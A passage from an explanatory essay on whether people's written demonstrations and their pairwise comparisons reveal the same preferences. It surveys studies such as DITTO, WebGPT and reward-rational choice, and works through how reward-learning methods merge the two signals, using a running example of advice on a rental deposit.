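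Someone with stable preferences could follow closely when driving and want more room as a passenger, because only the driver knows when the car is about to brake. So none of this has to be a preference reversal. Ruth's two tasks are more alike than driving and riding, since in both the answer is for a tenant who wants a deposit back. But she moves from writing to reading, and she could be as wrong about her own writing as the students were about their driving.

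### Four demonstrations against 500 comparisons

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, collected both demonstrations and pairwise comparisons for text. Their training method, DITTO, adapts a model to one person using fewer than ten demonstrations. It starts with a short round of supervised fine-tuning on those demonstrations. The model then writes several answers to the same prompts, and DITTO labels each one worse than the person's own answer. DITTO trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, then repeats the cycle with new answers from the updated model.

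DITTO also assumes that the model improves with each round, which gives a full ranking:

demonstrations ≥ latest version ≥ … ≥ first version

In each batch of training pairs, 70% compare a demonstration with the current version's answer, 20% compare a demonstration with an earlier version's, and 10% compare answers from two versions.

Nobody judges these pairs. DITTO assumes that the person's demonstrations earn the highest reward on average, an assumption it shares with other training methods. If Ruth supplied her four sentences and the model wrote a page with a sample letter, DITTO would record that she preferred the four sentences, even though she picked the page on Thursday.

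To find out how many comparisons it takes to match a demonstration, one of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also judged 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B, a small open model. Training on all 500 pairs didn't bring the model close to the demonstrated style. Pairs from a version already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations worked better, but matching DITTO would still have taken more than 500 pairs.

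Shaikh and colleagues explain that the sampled pairs were too far from the demonstrated style. If every email the model writes opens with "I hope this message finds you well," a judge can pick the less stiff of two stiff emails 500 times without showing the model what a natural one looks like. On this account, the comparisons contained too little information, but they did not contradict the demonstrations. The test was also poorly suited to finding a contradiction, because it involved one person, who judged the pairs with an ideal set of demonstrations in mind, and the win rates came from 20 pairs of outputs.

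The user study gives better evidence on whether demonstrations and pairwise judgments conflict. Sixteen people each wrote two emails for each of two tasks, such as asking an adviser for feedback. They could start from a draft by GPT-4, and typically rewrote nearly half of it. They then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which system had written each one.

| System | Share of comparisons won |
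|---|---|
| DITTO, trained on the person's four emails | 68.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the same emails | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the emails in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt the person wrote | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with no guidance | 27.3% |

The systems that learned from people's emails easily beat plain GPT-4, but they should have lost if people's choices generally reversed what they had written. These results could still hide a smaller conflict, for example if people wrote short emails but preferred slightly longer ones. People also have a special reason to want an email in their own name to sound like them, whereas Ruth's tenant doesn't care whether the advice sounds like Ruth. And the people writing emails had GPT-4's draft in front of them, so they could see an alternative while they wrote.

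### Readers who prefer the model's text

In most research on language models, one group of people writes the demonstrations and another group judges them against a model's text. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using the posters' own summaries as demonstrations. Their best model also learned from comparisons, and hired labellers preferred its summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time, after an adjustment for length. They preferred the summaries of a model trained only on the demonstrations 43% of the time.

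However, the labellers judged how well a summary would inform someone who couldn't read the post, while the posters wanted replies. One poster, who wanted advice on a first date at the beach, wrote a summary that included the word "terrified". The model's version mentioned cycling there and being "a bit nervous and excited". The model's is more informative, but the poster's might attract more answers. Stiennon and colleagues also couldn't afford to collect a comparable set of high-quality demonstrations, so we can't tell from the result whether comparisons beat good demonstrations or only hasty ones.

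Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, matched the two signals more closely by using one pool of 56 contractors for both tasks and giving very similar criteria for each. Demonstrators spent about 15 minutes per answer searching the web and quoting sources. Contractors preferred the best model's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time. But the model wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a reward model scored highest, whereas the demonstrator wrote one. A person who wrote 64 answers and kept the best would also beat their own usual work, so this result could occur without any conflict between what people write and what they like.

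In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic hired freelance writers to produce "fairly ideal" conversations, and separate crowdworkers compared the writers' answers with the models'. The crowdworkers preferred the main model's answers to the writers' 56% of the time, and those of a version trained only for helpfulness 51% of the time. The researchers warn that many of the prompts were easy. One writer, asked to explain fracking, gave two sentences and a questionable statistic, while the model gave a longer overview of the benefits and harms.

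Demonstrations do better when experts have enough time. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took tasks from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, who needed about seven hours for a typical task. Other professionals in the same occupations then compared the experts' work with the models' work blind. In October 2025, the best model's work won or tied 47.6% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since, so today's figure is probably higher, but that wouldn't mean anyone's preferences had changed. The share of readers who prefer a model's text depends on how good the model and the writers are, so it can't measure a conflict between demonstrations and comparisons.

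Small edits make a fairer test because the two texts are nearly the same. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with minimal changes, and separate judges preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, so editors and judges largely agreed about what made a summary better. When the edits shortened the summary, judges preferred the edited version only 76.4% of the time. This fits the earlier prediction from Hsee's dictionaries that comparisons favour longer answers, but the figure may also be lower because cutting a few words is less noticeable than adding a missing fact.

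### When expert writers are the judges

In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. AI models did the same. The same writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared the human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

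The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage for its writing quality. The figures in the first row are converted from the odds ratios that Chakrabarty and colleagues report.

| AI passage | Expert writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| From a model given instructions and examples | about 27% | about 57% |
| From a model fine-tuned on the author's complete works | 58% | 70% |

In the first row, the experts and the general readers pick opposite winners in the same kind of comparison. If a developer had collected demonstrations from the experts and comparisons from the general readers, the two kinds of data would have conflicted even if each person's preferences were consistent.

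The second row suggests that imitation, like comparison, can capture quality. Fine-tuning on an author's books imitates demonstrations and adds no new comparisons, yet it made the model's passages win comparisons, even when trained writers were the judges. The quality of the demonstrations seems to have made a large difference, which Stiennon and colleagues couldn't test with Reddit posters.

The writers never judged their own passages, so the experiment can't show whether any of them preferred a different kind of writing to their own. A writer who preferred the AI passage to a colleague's may have liked her own best.

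Readers can prefer a model's text to a person's even without comparing the two head to head. In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 people rated plans for handling research data, including human-written examples from the US National Institutes of Health. The odds of a more satisfied rating were about seven times higher for a GPT model's plans than for the human ones, but the human plans generally scored higher than a Llama model's.

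### Do people prefer the kind of answer they write?

*Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked at data in which people wrote all the answers and other people voted on them. If people like what they tend to write, answers more typical of human writing should be more popular.

Researchers measured how typical an answer is by fine-tuning a chatbot on human-written answers and checking how much this raised the answer's probability. The measure almost always distinguished human answers from the chatbot's own, but it only weakly predicted which of two answers people preferred. Among answers of similar length, its predictions were at or below chance. The same happened in two other datasets, where people had compared answers written by models.

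This is evidence against the simplest rule for reading demonstrations, that people prefer the answers they write more often. But the evidence is about crowds, and the people who write on a forum aren't necessarily the ones who vote, so each writer could still like what they write. The measure also captures any difference between human and chatbot writing, including typos and half-finished thoughts that the writers didn't want.

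Yuan and colleagues' main result is that training a model towards preferred answers moves it away from the mix of answers people give, a difference they call the *Turing-test gap*. This gap doesn't prove that demonstrations and comparisons conflict. Suppose 80% of people write a long answer about the deposit, 20% write a short one, and the long answer's reward is higher by 1. With a penalty of strength 1 for drifting from the starting model, RLHF's target is each answer's share multiplied by exp(reward), then rescaled. The long answer gets 0.8 × 2.72 = 2.18 and the short one 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the target is 92% long answers.

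Here people mostly write long answers and also prefer them, so the signals agree, but a gap remains between 80% and 92%. Such a gap opens whenever training favours some answers over others, for whatever reason. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, models also moved away from human writing when training favoured the less popular answers or gave extra weight to answers at random.

### Models that write one way and judge another

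Researchers can easily have the same language model both write answers and judge them. In *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked eight models to write answers that would deserve scores from 1 to 5, and separately to pick the better of two existing answers. They then ranked qualities such as length, fluency and accuracy by how strongly each was associated with the higher-scoring or preferred answers, and compared the result with the ranking implied by human judgments.

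The models' highest correlation with people was 0.822 when they judged and 0.289 when they wrote. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always made a summary longer when aiming for a higher score, while people cared more about whether the summary kept the purpose of the post. People also tended to dislike summaries with many words that weren't in the original, but GPT-4o used more such words in the summaries it wrote to score higher.

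This may not be a machine version of Ruth's inconsistency, because people in the experiment never had to write. Oh and colleagues measured human preferences only through judgments of existing answers, and they say they assume these preferences stay the same in writing and judging. Human writers might have differed from human judges just as much. The writing task was also artificial. The easiest way to write a summary worth 2 out of 5 is to leave things out, so length follows the score even if the writer doesn't value length.

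*Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values that models favoured in short answers to everyday dilemmas with those they favoured in longer arguments. The two matched more closely after alignment training, and the match also varied with the number of arguments the models had to give. Because models' consistency depends on their training and the task, it is a poor guide to how consistent people are.

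### Explanations that don't involve a reversal

Suppose a developer finds that demonstrations favour short answers about deposits and comparisons favour long ones. A preference reversal could be the cause, but there are at least four other possible causes, and a different change would be expected to close the gap in each case.

| Possible cause | The gap should close if |
|---|---|
| People recognise better answers than they can write | A model drafts the answer to their instructions |
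| People write demonstrations in order to teach | They write for a reader and don't know that a model will learn from it |
| Writing and comparing offer different options | They see what an answer could include before they write |
| Different people write and compare | The same people do both |
| Writing and comparing bring out different preferences | None of these changes is made, or all of them: the gap should remain |

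*Skill.* Stiennon and colleagues expect learning from comparisons to work best where good demonstrations take a lot of skill or time. The trained writers preferred AI passages to their colleagues' work, which suggests that even experts can recognise good writing that people like them don't produce. But skill should matter only for features that are hard to produce. A lack of skill could explain why Ruth didn't draft a legal letter, but not why she left out a line of sympathy. Leaving more room on the road isn't difficult either, although the simulator's sensitive steering and stiff brakes may have made the students' driving rougher than they wanted.

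People's demonstrations may differ from what they prefer because they are trying to teach. A driving instructor, for example, may brake early and obviously so that the learner notices. If Ruth knows that a model will learn from her answer, she might likewise leave out anything that distracts from the main lesson, which is to put the request in writing. Her demonstration would then be plainer than what she would send a real tenant. But teaching isn't needed to produce a gap. Basu and colleagues' students weren't teaching anyone, since they were told to drive normally, and their driving still differed from what they preferred. None of these experiments varied what writers believed their answers were for, so it is unknown whether teaching widens the gap when people write for a model.

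*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger one beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

The same mistake can happen with text. The usual model of a demonstrator extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two options. The probability of an answer is exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over every answer the person could have given. Suppose the answer with a sample letter has reward 2 for Ruth and the short answer has reward 1. If the letter never occurs to her, she writes the short answer every time. A developer who assumes she considered both would expect the short answer only 27% of the time. When she keeps writing the short answer, the developer will wrongly infer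 that she prefers it.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulations where a learner watches a simulated person cross a grid that contains lava. In one, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and all of these crossed lava. The learner assumed that the person could also have chosen a route that avoided both the lava and the goal, so it badly misjudged what the person wanted. In other simulations, with randomly chosen sets of options, the mistake usually did no harm. The worst results came when the learner assumed the person had an excellent option that they didn't have, and also overlooked some that they did have. A sample letter that never crossed Ruth's mind would be an example of an excellent option that she didn't have.

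Comparisons have a related weakness, because a judge can choose only among the responses the model generates. The 500 pairs in the DITTO test had this problem.

Showing people more options may not be enough, since seeing the other bet didn't make reversals in pricing any rarer. But pricing a bet doesn't require inventing anything, whereas Ruth has to think of the letter before she can include it, so a list of possible features should help writers more than seeing the other bet helped with pricing.

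The best-supported explanation is that demonstrations and comparisons reflect the preferences of different people. Expert writers and general readers picked opposite winners from the same AI and human passages, and in the studies of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's assistant, the writers and judges came from separate groups. Even in *WebGPT*, where both tasks drew on one pool of contractors, the 56% is a figure for the whole pool, so we can't tell from it whether any contractor's demonstrations conflicted with their own comparisons.

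### An experiment that could separate the explanations

We found no study in which the same people wrote answers and then compared answers to the same prompts in a way that could reveal a systematic reversal. Shaikh and colleagues' study with 16 users comes closest, but the users compared emails for new tasks, and the systems' emails differed in many ways at once.

A better experiment would test one feature chosen in advance, such as whether an answer includes a sample letter. Two hundred people would each write answers to eight requests for practical advice. A few weeks later, they would see two answers to each request, identical except that only one included a letter, and pick the better one. Everyone would write first, because the comparisons would give people the idea of including a letter. The guidelines would set the same priorities for both tasks.

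The experimenters would divide people at random into four groups of 50, which differ only in how they write:

- People in the first group write without help and know that their answers will train a model.
- Those in the second write for a tenant or another person with a real problem, and nobody mentions training.
- The third group has the same instructions as the first, plus a list of things an answer could include, with a letter among them.
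- The last group writes for a real person, has the list, and tells a model what to put in the answer, to rule out differences in skill and effort.

The experimenters would then count the people in each group who usually write without a letter but usually pick the answer with one, and those who do the opposite. If the counts were 24 and 4 in the first group, random error alone would be unlikely to explain the imbalance, and differences between people couldn't explain it. If writing for a real person brought the counts close together, teaching would be the likely cause. If the list brought them close together, the writers had probably not thought of a letter. If the imbalance disappeared only in the last group, skill or effort would be the best explanation, though a combination of causes could produce the same result.

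If the counts were still about 24 and 4 in the last group, none of the four rival explanations would be enough to explain them, and a preference reversal would be the most plausible remaining explanation. Everyone would also need to repeat both tasks, to show how much of the inconsistency is noise. The experimenters should try a second feature too, such as a line of sympathy, because a reversal for letters might not extend to anything else.

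The experiment wouldn't be expensive. If writing an answer takes 15 minutes and comparing two takes 10, as in *WebGPT*, one round would take about 670 hours. At the $30 an hour that Shaikh and colleagues paid, a round would cost about $20,000, or about $40,000 with the repeat.

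## The mathematical assumption that both signals express one reward

Developers can merge demonstrations and comparisons if they assume that both express the same reward. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) stated this assumption in a very general form in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which the person makes with some error but always in pursuit of the same reward.

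The assumption covers behaviour that doesn't look like feedback. Someone who switches off a robot has chosen "off" over "carry on", so the robot can infer that what it was about to do had a low reward. Researchers still use it, and *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies it to six kinds of feedback, including ratings, comparisons and demonstrations.

### One formula for both signals

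If C is the set of options and r is the reward, the probability that a person chooses option c is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / (sum of exp(β r(c′)) over every option c′ in C)

Some feedback needs translating before it has a reward. Switching off the robot, for example, becomes "the robot stands still from now on". Answers need no translation, so the two signals differ only in their options. For a comparison, C contains the two answers on the screen:

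P(A preferred to B | r) = exp(β r(A)) / (exp(β r(A)) + exp(β r(B)))

For a demonstration, C contains every answer the person could have written:

P(A written | r) = exp(β r(A)) / (sum of exp(β r(y)) over every possible answer y)

These are the Bradley-Terry formula and its extension to demonstrations, with β added. β, the *rationality coefficient*, measures how reliably the person picks the option with the higher reward. If two answers differ in reward by 1, Ruth picks the better one 50% of the time when β is 0, 73% when it is 1 and 99% when it is 5. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that people settle, on average, for a reward within some margin of the best one, and are otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A wider margin gives a lower β.

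The same β has very different consequences in the two tasks. Suppose Ruth could write any of 1,000 answers, one with reward 6 and the other 999 with reward 4. With β at 1, she would pick the best answer over any one of the others 88% of the time. But she would write it less than 1% of the time, because there are so many others. With β at 5, she would write it 96% of the time.

To combine the signals, Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all the responses:

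P(all responses | r) = P(c₁ | r, C₁, β₁) × P(c₂ | r, C₂, β₂) × …

The rewards that best fit the data are those that maximize this product. Each response has its own options and can have its own β, but r is the same in every factor, which expresses procedure invariance mathematically.

Multiplying also assumes that the responses are independent once we know the reward. If Ruth never thinks of including a sample letter, a hundred demonstrations without one all repeat the same oversight, but the formula counts them as a hundred separate pieces of evidence.

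### Two answers and two sets of weights

Now suppose that Ruth cares about accuracy and brevity, and that accuracy counts for more when she compares answers than when she writes one. This is the kind of shift that the contingent weighting model describes. Two possible answers about the deposit have these scores out of 10:

| | Accuracy | Brevity | Reward when comparing (weights 0.7 and 0.3) | Reward when writing (weights 0.5 and 0.5) |
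|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 8 | 3 | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Answer B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

In the formula, the odds that Ruth writes A instead of B don't depend on what else she could have written, so we can look only at the times she writes one of the two. With β at 1, she favours A in 62% of comparisons and writes it in 38% of those demonstrations.

A developer who assumes a single reward has to find one difference in reward between A and B that fits both signals. The best-fitting difference reproduces the overall percentage in the pooled data.

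| Data mix | Pooled responses favouring A | Fitted reward of A minus B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three demonstrations per comparison | 44% | −0.25 | B |
| Equal amounts | 50% | 0 | Neither |
| Three comparisons per demonstration | 56% | 0.25 | A |

With equal amounts of data from each task, the estimated weight on accuracy is 60%, halfway between the 70% Ruth gives it in one task and the 50% she gives it in the other. A and B score the same at that weight, so Ruth appears indifferent between them, even though she has a preference in each task.

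More data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong estimate. With 300 comparisons and 100 demonstrations, the fitted gap is 0.25, with a standard error of about 0.1. If the developer collects a hundred times as many of each, the gap stays at 0.25 and the standard error falls to 0.01.

The false confidence is even greater if the developer considers only two possibilities, that Ruth's true weights are 0.7 and 0.3 or that they are 0.5 and 0.5. Each response favouring A multiplies the odds of the first possibility by 1.65, and each response favouring B divides them by the same amount. If her responses split as expected, the 100 demonstrations alone favour equal weights by about 160,000 to 1. With the 300 comparisons added, the combined data favour 0.7 and 0.3 by about 26 billion to 1.

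The mix usually depends on the budget. For InstructGPT, the rankings yielded at least 198,000 pairs, so multiplying likelihoods would have given comparisons a majority over demonstrations of at least 15 to 1. (Pairs from one ranking aren't independent, so the real imbalance in evidence is smaller.)

The pooled data wouldn't reveal the conflict, because a single reward gap can reproduce any percentage for one pair of answers. Even with many different pairs, Ruth's pooled responses would look much like those of someone who consistently gives accuracy 60% of the weight. The developer has to fit the two signals separately to see that they disagree.

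### What separate rationality coefficients can fix

Suppose instead that Ruth uses weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in both tasks but writes in a hurry, so that β is 1 for comparisons and 0.2 for demonstrations. She then favours A in 62% of comparisons and 52% of demonstrations. If the developer assumes that β is 1 for both and has equal amounts of data, the fitted gap is 0.30 instead of the true 0.5. With the correct β for each task, both signals give a gap of 0.5, so separate coefficients solve the problem when only the noise differs.

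They can't solve it when the weights differ. β multiplies the whole reward, so it can turn weights of 0.7 and 0.3 into 0.35 and 0.15, or into 1.4 and 0.6, but never into 0.5 and 0.5. To explain why Ruth writes A only 38% of the time when A's reward is higher by 0.5, β would have to be −1, which would mean she tends to write the answer with the lower reward.

If the developer rules out negative values, the best fit for A and B sets β to 0 for the signal with less data, which treats that signal as coin flips. With separate coefficients, the fitted reward therefore follows only one signal instead of compromising between the two, and the budget still determines which one. The result would be less extreme with a wider variety of answers, because the two sets of weights agree about many pairs.

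Marketing researchers faced the same problem decades ago. In *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, Swait and Louviere (1993) point out that noisier data produce smaller estimated weights, so two datasets can yield different weights even when people want the same things in both. They propose testing separately for differences in noise and differences in weights. The usual test fits both datasets with one set of weights and a free multiplier for noise, then fits each dataset with its own weights. If separate weights fit much better, noise alone can't explain the difference. A developer could run this test on demonstrations and comparisons, provided accuracy and brevity vary independently across the answers.

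β is hard to measure because choices reveal only β multiplied by the reward, so doubling β and halving every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, get around this by assigning the rewards themselves. Their participants, first simulated and then real, move through a grid whose coloured squares carry known rewards, and give feedback as if those rewards were their own. The researchers find the β that best explains each kind of feedback, then use it to infer unknown rewards.

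In simulations with very noisy feedback, the fitted values worked much better than setting β to 1 throughout. Overestimating β did more damage than underestimating it. Suppose Ruth slips once and picks an answer whose reward is lower by 1. The probability of that slip is 27% if β is 1 but only 0.7% if β is 5, so a developer who assumes 5 would nearly rule out her true reward after one mistake. Underestimating β mostly leaves the developer less certain than necessary.

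Ghosal and colleagues also tested seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Slippery controls made the demonstrations hard. Fitting β improved what the program learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if demonstrations were simply noisier than comparisons.

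Their simulations also cast doubt on the usual order of collecting demonstrations first and comparisons second, which Jeon and colleagues had found to work best in their own tests. When people were equally reliable in both tasks, the program learned more from demonstrations if they were highly reliable and more from comparisons if they were not. An unreliable writer can produce an uninformative answer in many ways, while a comparison can present two answers that differ in a way that matters.

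Systematic biases were harder to handle. Fitting β helped with simulated people who paid too much attention to immediate rewards or to the most intense moments, but not with people who were too optimistic about what would happen. Even where it helped, the program often did much worse than one given the exact bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that biases hurt inference far more when the program treated them as noise than when it accounted for them correctly. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because a bigger one is too far away to notice. A program that models only noise infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the other.

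Calibration could also hide the shift the developer is looking for. Ruth would be applying weights that somebody gave her, like the students in Huber and colleagues' study, whose choices showed no prominence effect. Her calibration answers might show the same weights in both tasks, but the weights might differ again when she went back to her own values.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the bias

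*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the developer cannot learn both Ruth's preferences and her biases from her behaviour without further assumptions. The paper uses *planner* to mean whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, and for any behaviour and any reward, some planner connects them.

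Ruth's short answers therefore fit all of these accounts:

- She wants short answers and writes what she wants.
- She has no preference and writes short answers out of habit.
- She wants long answers and always does the opposite of what she wants.

Watching her for longer doesn't help, because each account can be extended to predict everything she does. The accounts lead to opposite recommendations, whereas the ordinary ambiguity about a reward's zero point leaves the ranking unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, whatever an AI system does, some reward that fits the observed behaviour makes its performance at least half as bad as the worst possible.

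Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the third account, absurd as it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A program that already describes Ruth's behaviour needs only a few extra instructions to describe any of the three accounts. Reversing both what she wants and how she acts on it, in any account, gives another account that predicts the same behaviour and is about as simple.

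They argue that a realistic account would have to be longer because it must specify each of her biases and how strong it is. This last step is a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language, although they expect the result to hold in any reasonable one.

People can still infer what others want, and they often agree about when someone has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as an error, and that they can't get these from observation. A developer needs such assumptions too. It is easy to accept that Ruth is not trying to write bad answers, but much more contentious to assume that her comparisons reflect her values better than her writing does.

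In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that even very mild errors in the assumed link between reward and behaviour can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that the noisy-choice formula tolerates many more errors than the older assumption that people always act optimally, which tolerates none. Both analyses concern demonstrations, so they don't show how large the errors would be for comparisons.

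### When a second signal helps

Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies when comparisons are added, because comparing is also behaviour. Suppose unlimited data show that Ruth gives accuracy a weight of 0.7 when comparing and 0.5 when writing. Her true weight could be 0.7 if writing distorts it, 0.5 if comparing does, or another value, such as 0.6 or 0.9, if both do. Having both signals shows that a single set of weights can't explain both tasks, which neither signal could show alone. Deciding which weight to trust takes a further assumption.

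If the developer's models of both tasks are correct, a second signal can narrow down the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that comparisons can only reveal the effect of features that differ between the answers. If both answers in every pair are equally long, the developer can't learn from comparisons how much people value brevity, but demonstrations of varying length could provide that information.

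Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove more generally that each source of data leaves some rewards indistinguishable, however much of it is collected. Combining two sources leaves less ambiguity than either does alone if each can separate rewards that the other can't. But most sources they studied leave similar ambiguities within one environment. Their proofs also assume that people respond exactly as modelled, which Skalse and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

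In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) combine signals by listing the rewards that each signal allows and keeping those that appear on every list. This makes a conflict easier to see. With unlimited data, Ruth's comparisons allow only rewards that put A ahead by 0.5, and her demonstrations allow only rewards that put B ahead by 0.5, so no reward is on both lists.

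Lazzati and Metelli assume that the true reward is on every list, so their method has no next step when the lists don't overlap. But the developer would at least see that something was wrong, whereas multiplying the likelihoods would lead them to conclude that Ruth is indifferent. With limited data, the developer could check whether the two ranges of plausible gaps overlap.

Other signals can supply information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each answer its own average reward and spread (standard deviation). Comparisons alone can't determine both values, but we can determine them if we also know how often the answer's reward exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. Suppose 84% of people's rewards for an answer are above 0 and 50% are above 1. If the rewards follow a bell curve, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.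 This works only if the thresholds and the comparisons reflect the same underlying reward, so the method doesn't test procedure invariance.

Economists have a way to link two signals with a weaker assumption. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) joins what people say they would do with what they do. It assumes only that the same unobserved characteristics of a person influence both, so people's answers to hypothetical questions can differ from their real choices.

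The link is much less informative when different people provide the demonstrations and the comparisons. Suppose 60% of one group write short answers and 60% of another group prefer long ones. If the groups are otherwise alike, the share of people who would both write short answers and prefer long ones could be anything from 20% to 60%, and more data from separate groups wouldn't narrow that range. A lab has this problem if it hires one team to write answers and another to judge them.

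### What comparisons recover on their own

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, spell out what the Bradley-Terry formula assumes about annotators. It assumes that each answer has a fixed value, to which each annotator adds a personal bias. It also assumes that the difference between an annotator's biases for any two answers varies from person to person around zero, following the same bell-shaped curve for every pair.

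If comparing makes nearly everyone pay more attention to accuracy, the biases no longer centre on zero. The formula can't separate this shared bias from the value of the answers, so the reward model learns their sum. Sun and colleagues also argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, since developers use it to find the best one. Many errors are therefore harmless, but a reversal still matters because it changes the order.

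The noise in people's choices helps show how strongly they prefer one option to another. If Ruth always picked A over B, we would know that she prefers A but not by how much. If she picks A 62% of the time, the formula gives a reward gap of 0.5. Skalse and colleagues prove that noisy comparisons can therefore reveal more about a reward than perfect ones, but they caution that this depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

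*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) starts from the data instead of assuming that a reward exists. The Bradley-Terry formula fits the data exactly only if the odds multiply. For example, if people prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Otherwise, training finds the rewards that best fit the data, and pairs that people compared more often count for more.

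Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If people compare all three pairs equally often, the three answers get equal fitted rewards. If nobody compares A with C, the fitted rewards predict that 84% of people would prefer A to C, when only 30% do. So the mix of comparisons can determine which answer gets the highest reward, even without demonstrations.

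A good fit doesn't prove that the rewards describe anyone's preferences. Pukdee and colleagues show that the formula fits automatically when the winning and losing answers to a prompt come from two independent sources, as when a developer pairs a good model's outputs with a bad model's.

The size of the learned gaps can also depend on how developers collect the data. Developers often have a model write several answers, then pair the best one with a rejected one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, assume that a true reward determines which answer is best. They prove that training recovers the true order when the rejected answer comes from a separate draw. In the more common versions, where the rejected answer comes from the same batch, the learned rewards approach this result as the batch grows.

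The gaps, however, change with the number of answers in the batch. Suppose a model writes four different answers equally often. If the winner is the best of two draws, the learned gap between the top two answers is 0.34. If it is the best of eight, the gap is 2.2, although nobody's preferences have changed. If a developer then multiplied in some demonstrations, those demonstrations would be much less able to overturn the order in the second case.

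## Training methods that merge the two signals

Developers rarely multiply the two likelihoods. Most train on demonstrations first and comparisons second, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Others train on both at once, or create artificial comparisons in which each demonstration is the preferred answer. If Ruth's demonstrations and comparisons favour different answers, these methods can produce different models from the same data.

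### Demonstrations first, comparisons second

*Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) analyzes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning when there are only a few possible answers. Fine-tuning makes the model give each answer as often as the person wrote it. Reinforcement learning, with the usual penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, then multiplies each answer's share by exp(reward / penalty strength) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. In effect, training adds the reward learned from comparisons to a reward already implicit in the demonstrations.

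Of the two answers about the deposit in the last section, A is more accurate and B is briefer. Ruth writes A 38% of the time but picks it 62% of the time when comparing the two, so the reward learned from her comparisons is about 0.5 higher for A than for B.

| Penalty strength | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 99% |

A strong penalty keeps the model close to what Ruth wrote, while a weak one lets the comparisons override her demonstrations, so that the model gives A far more often than she picked it. By choosing the penalty's strength, the developer therefore settles the conflict, often without knowing it exists.

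In this simplified setting, fine-tuning gives zero probability to any answer that Ruth never writes, and no reward can raise it. Li and colleagues simulate this with demonstrations that cover only about 45 of 50 possible actions. Training in sequence never recovers the missing actions, even though the comparisons cover all 50. A real language model keeps a small probability for a sample letter from its earlier training, so the comparisons can still raise that probability, but it starts low.

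Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, trained agents on nine video games in roughly this order. The agent first learned to imitate demonstrations recorded by an expert game tester. An annotator then compared pairs of clips of the agent's play, each under two seconds long, and a reward model learned from these choices using the Bradley-Terry formula. Training then alternated between practice with the learned reward and new comparisons of the agent's latest play.

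They had no penalty for moving away from the starting agent. Instead, the demonstrations stayed in the training data, and the agent minimised a loss with three parts:

J = J_reward + λ₂ J_imitation + λ₃ J_size

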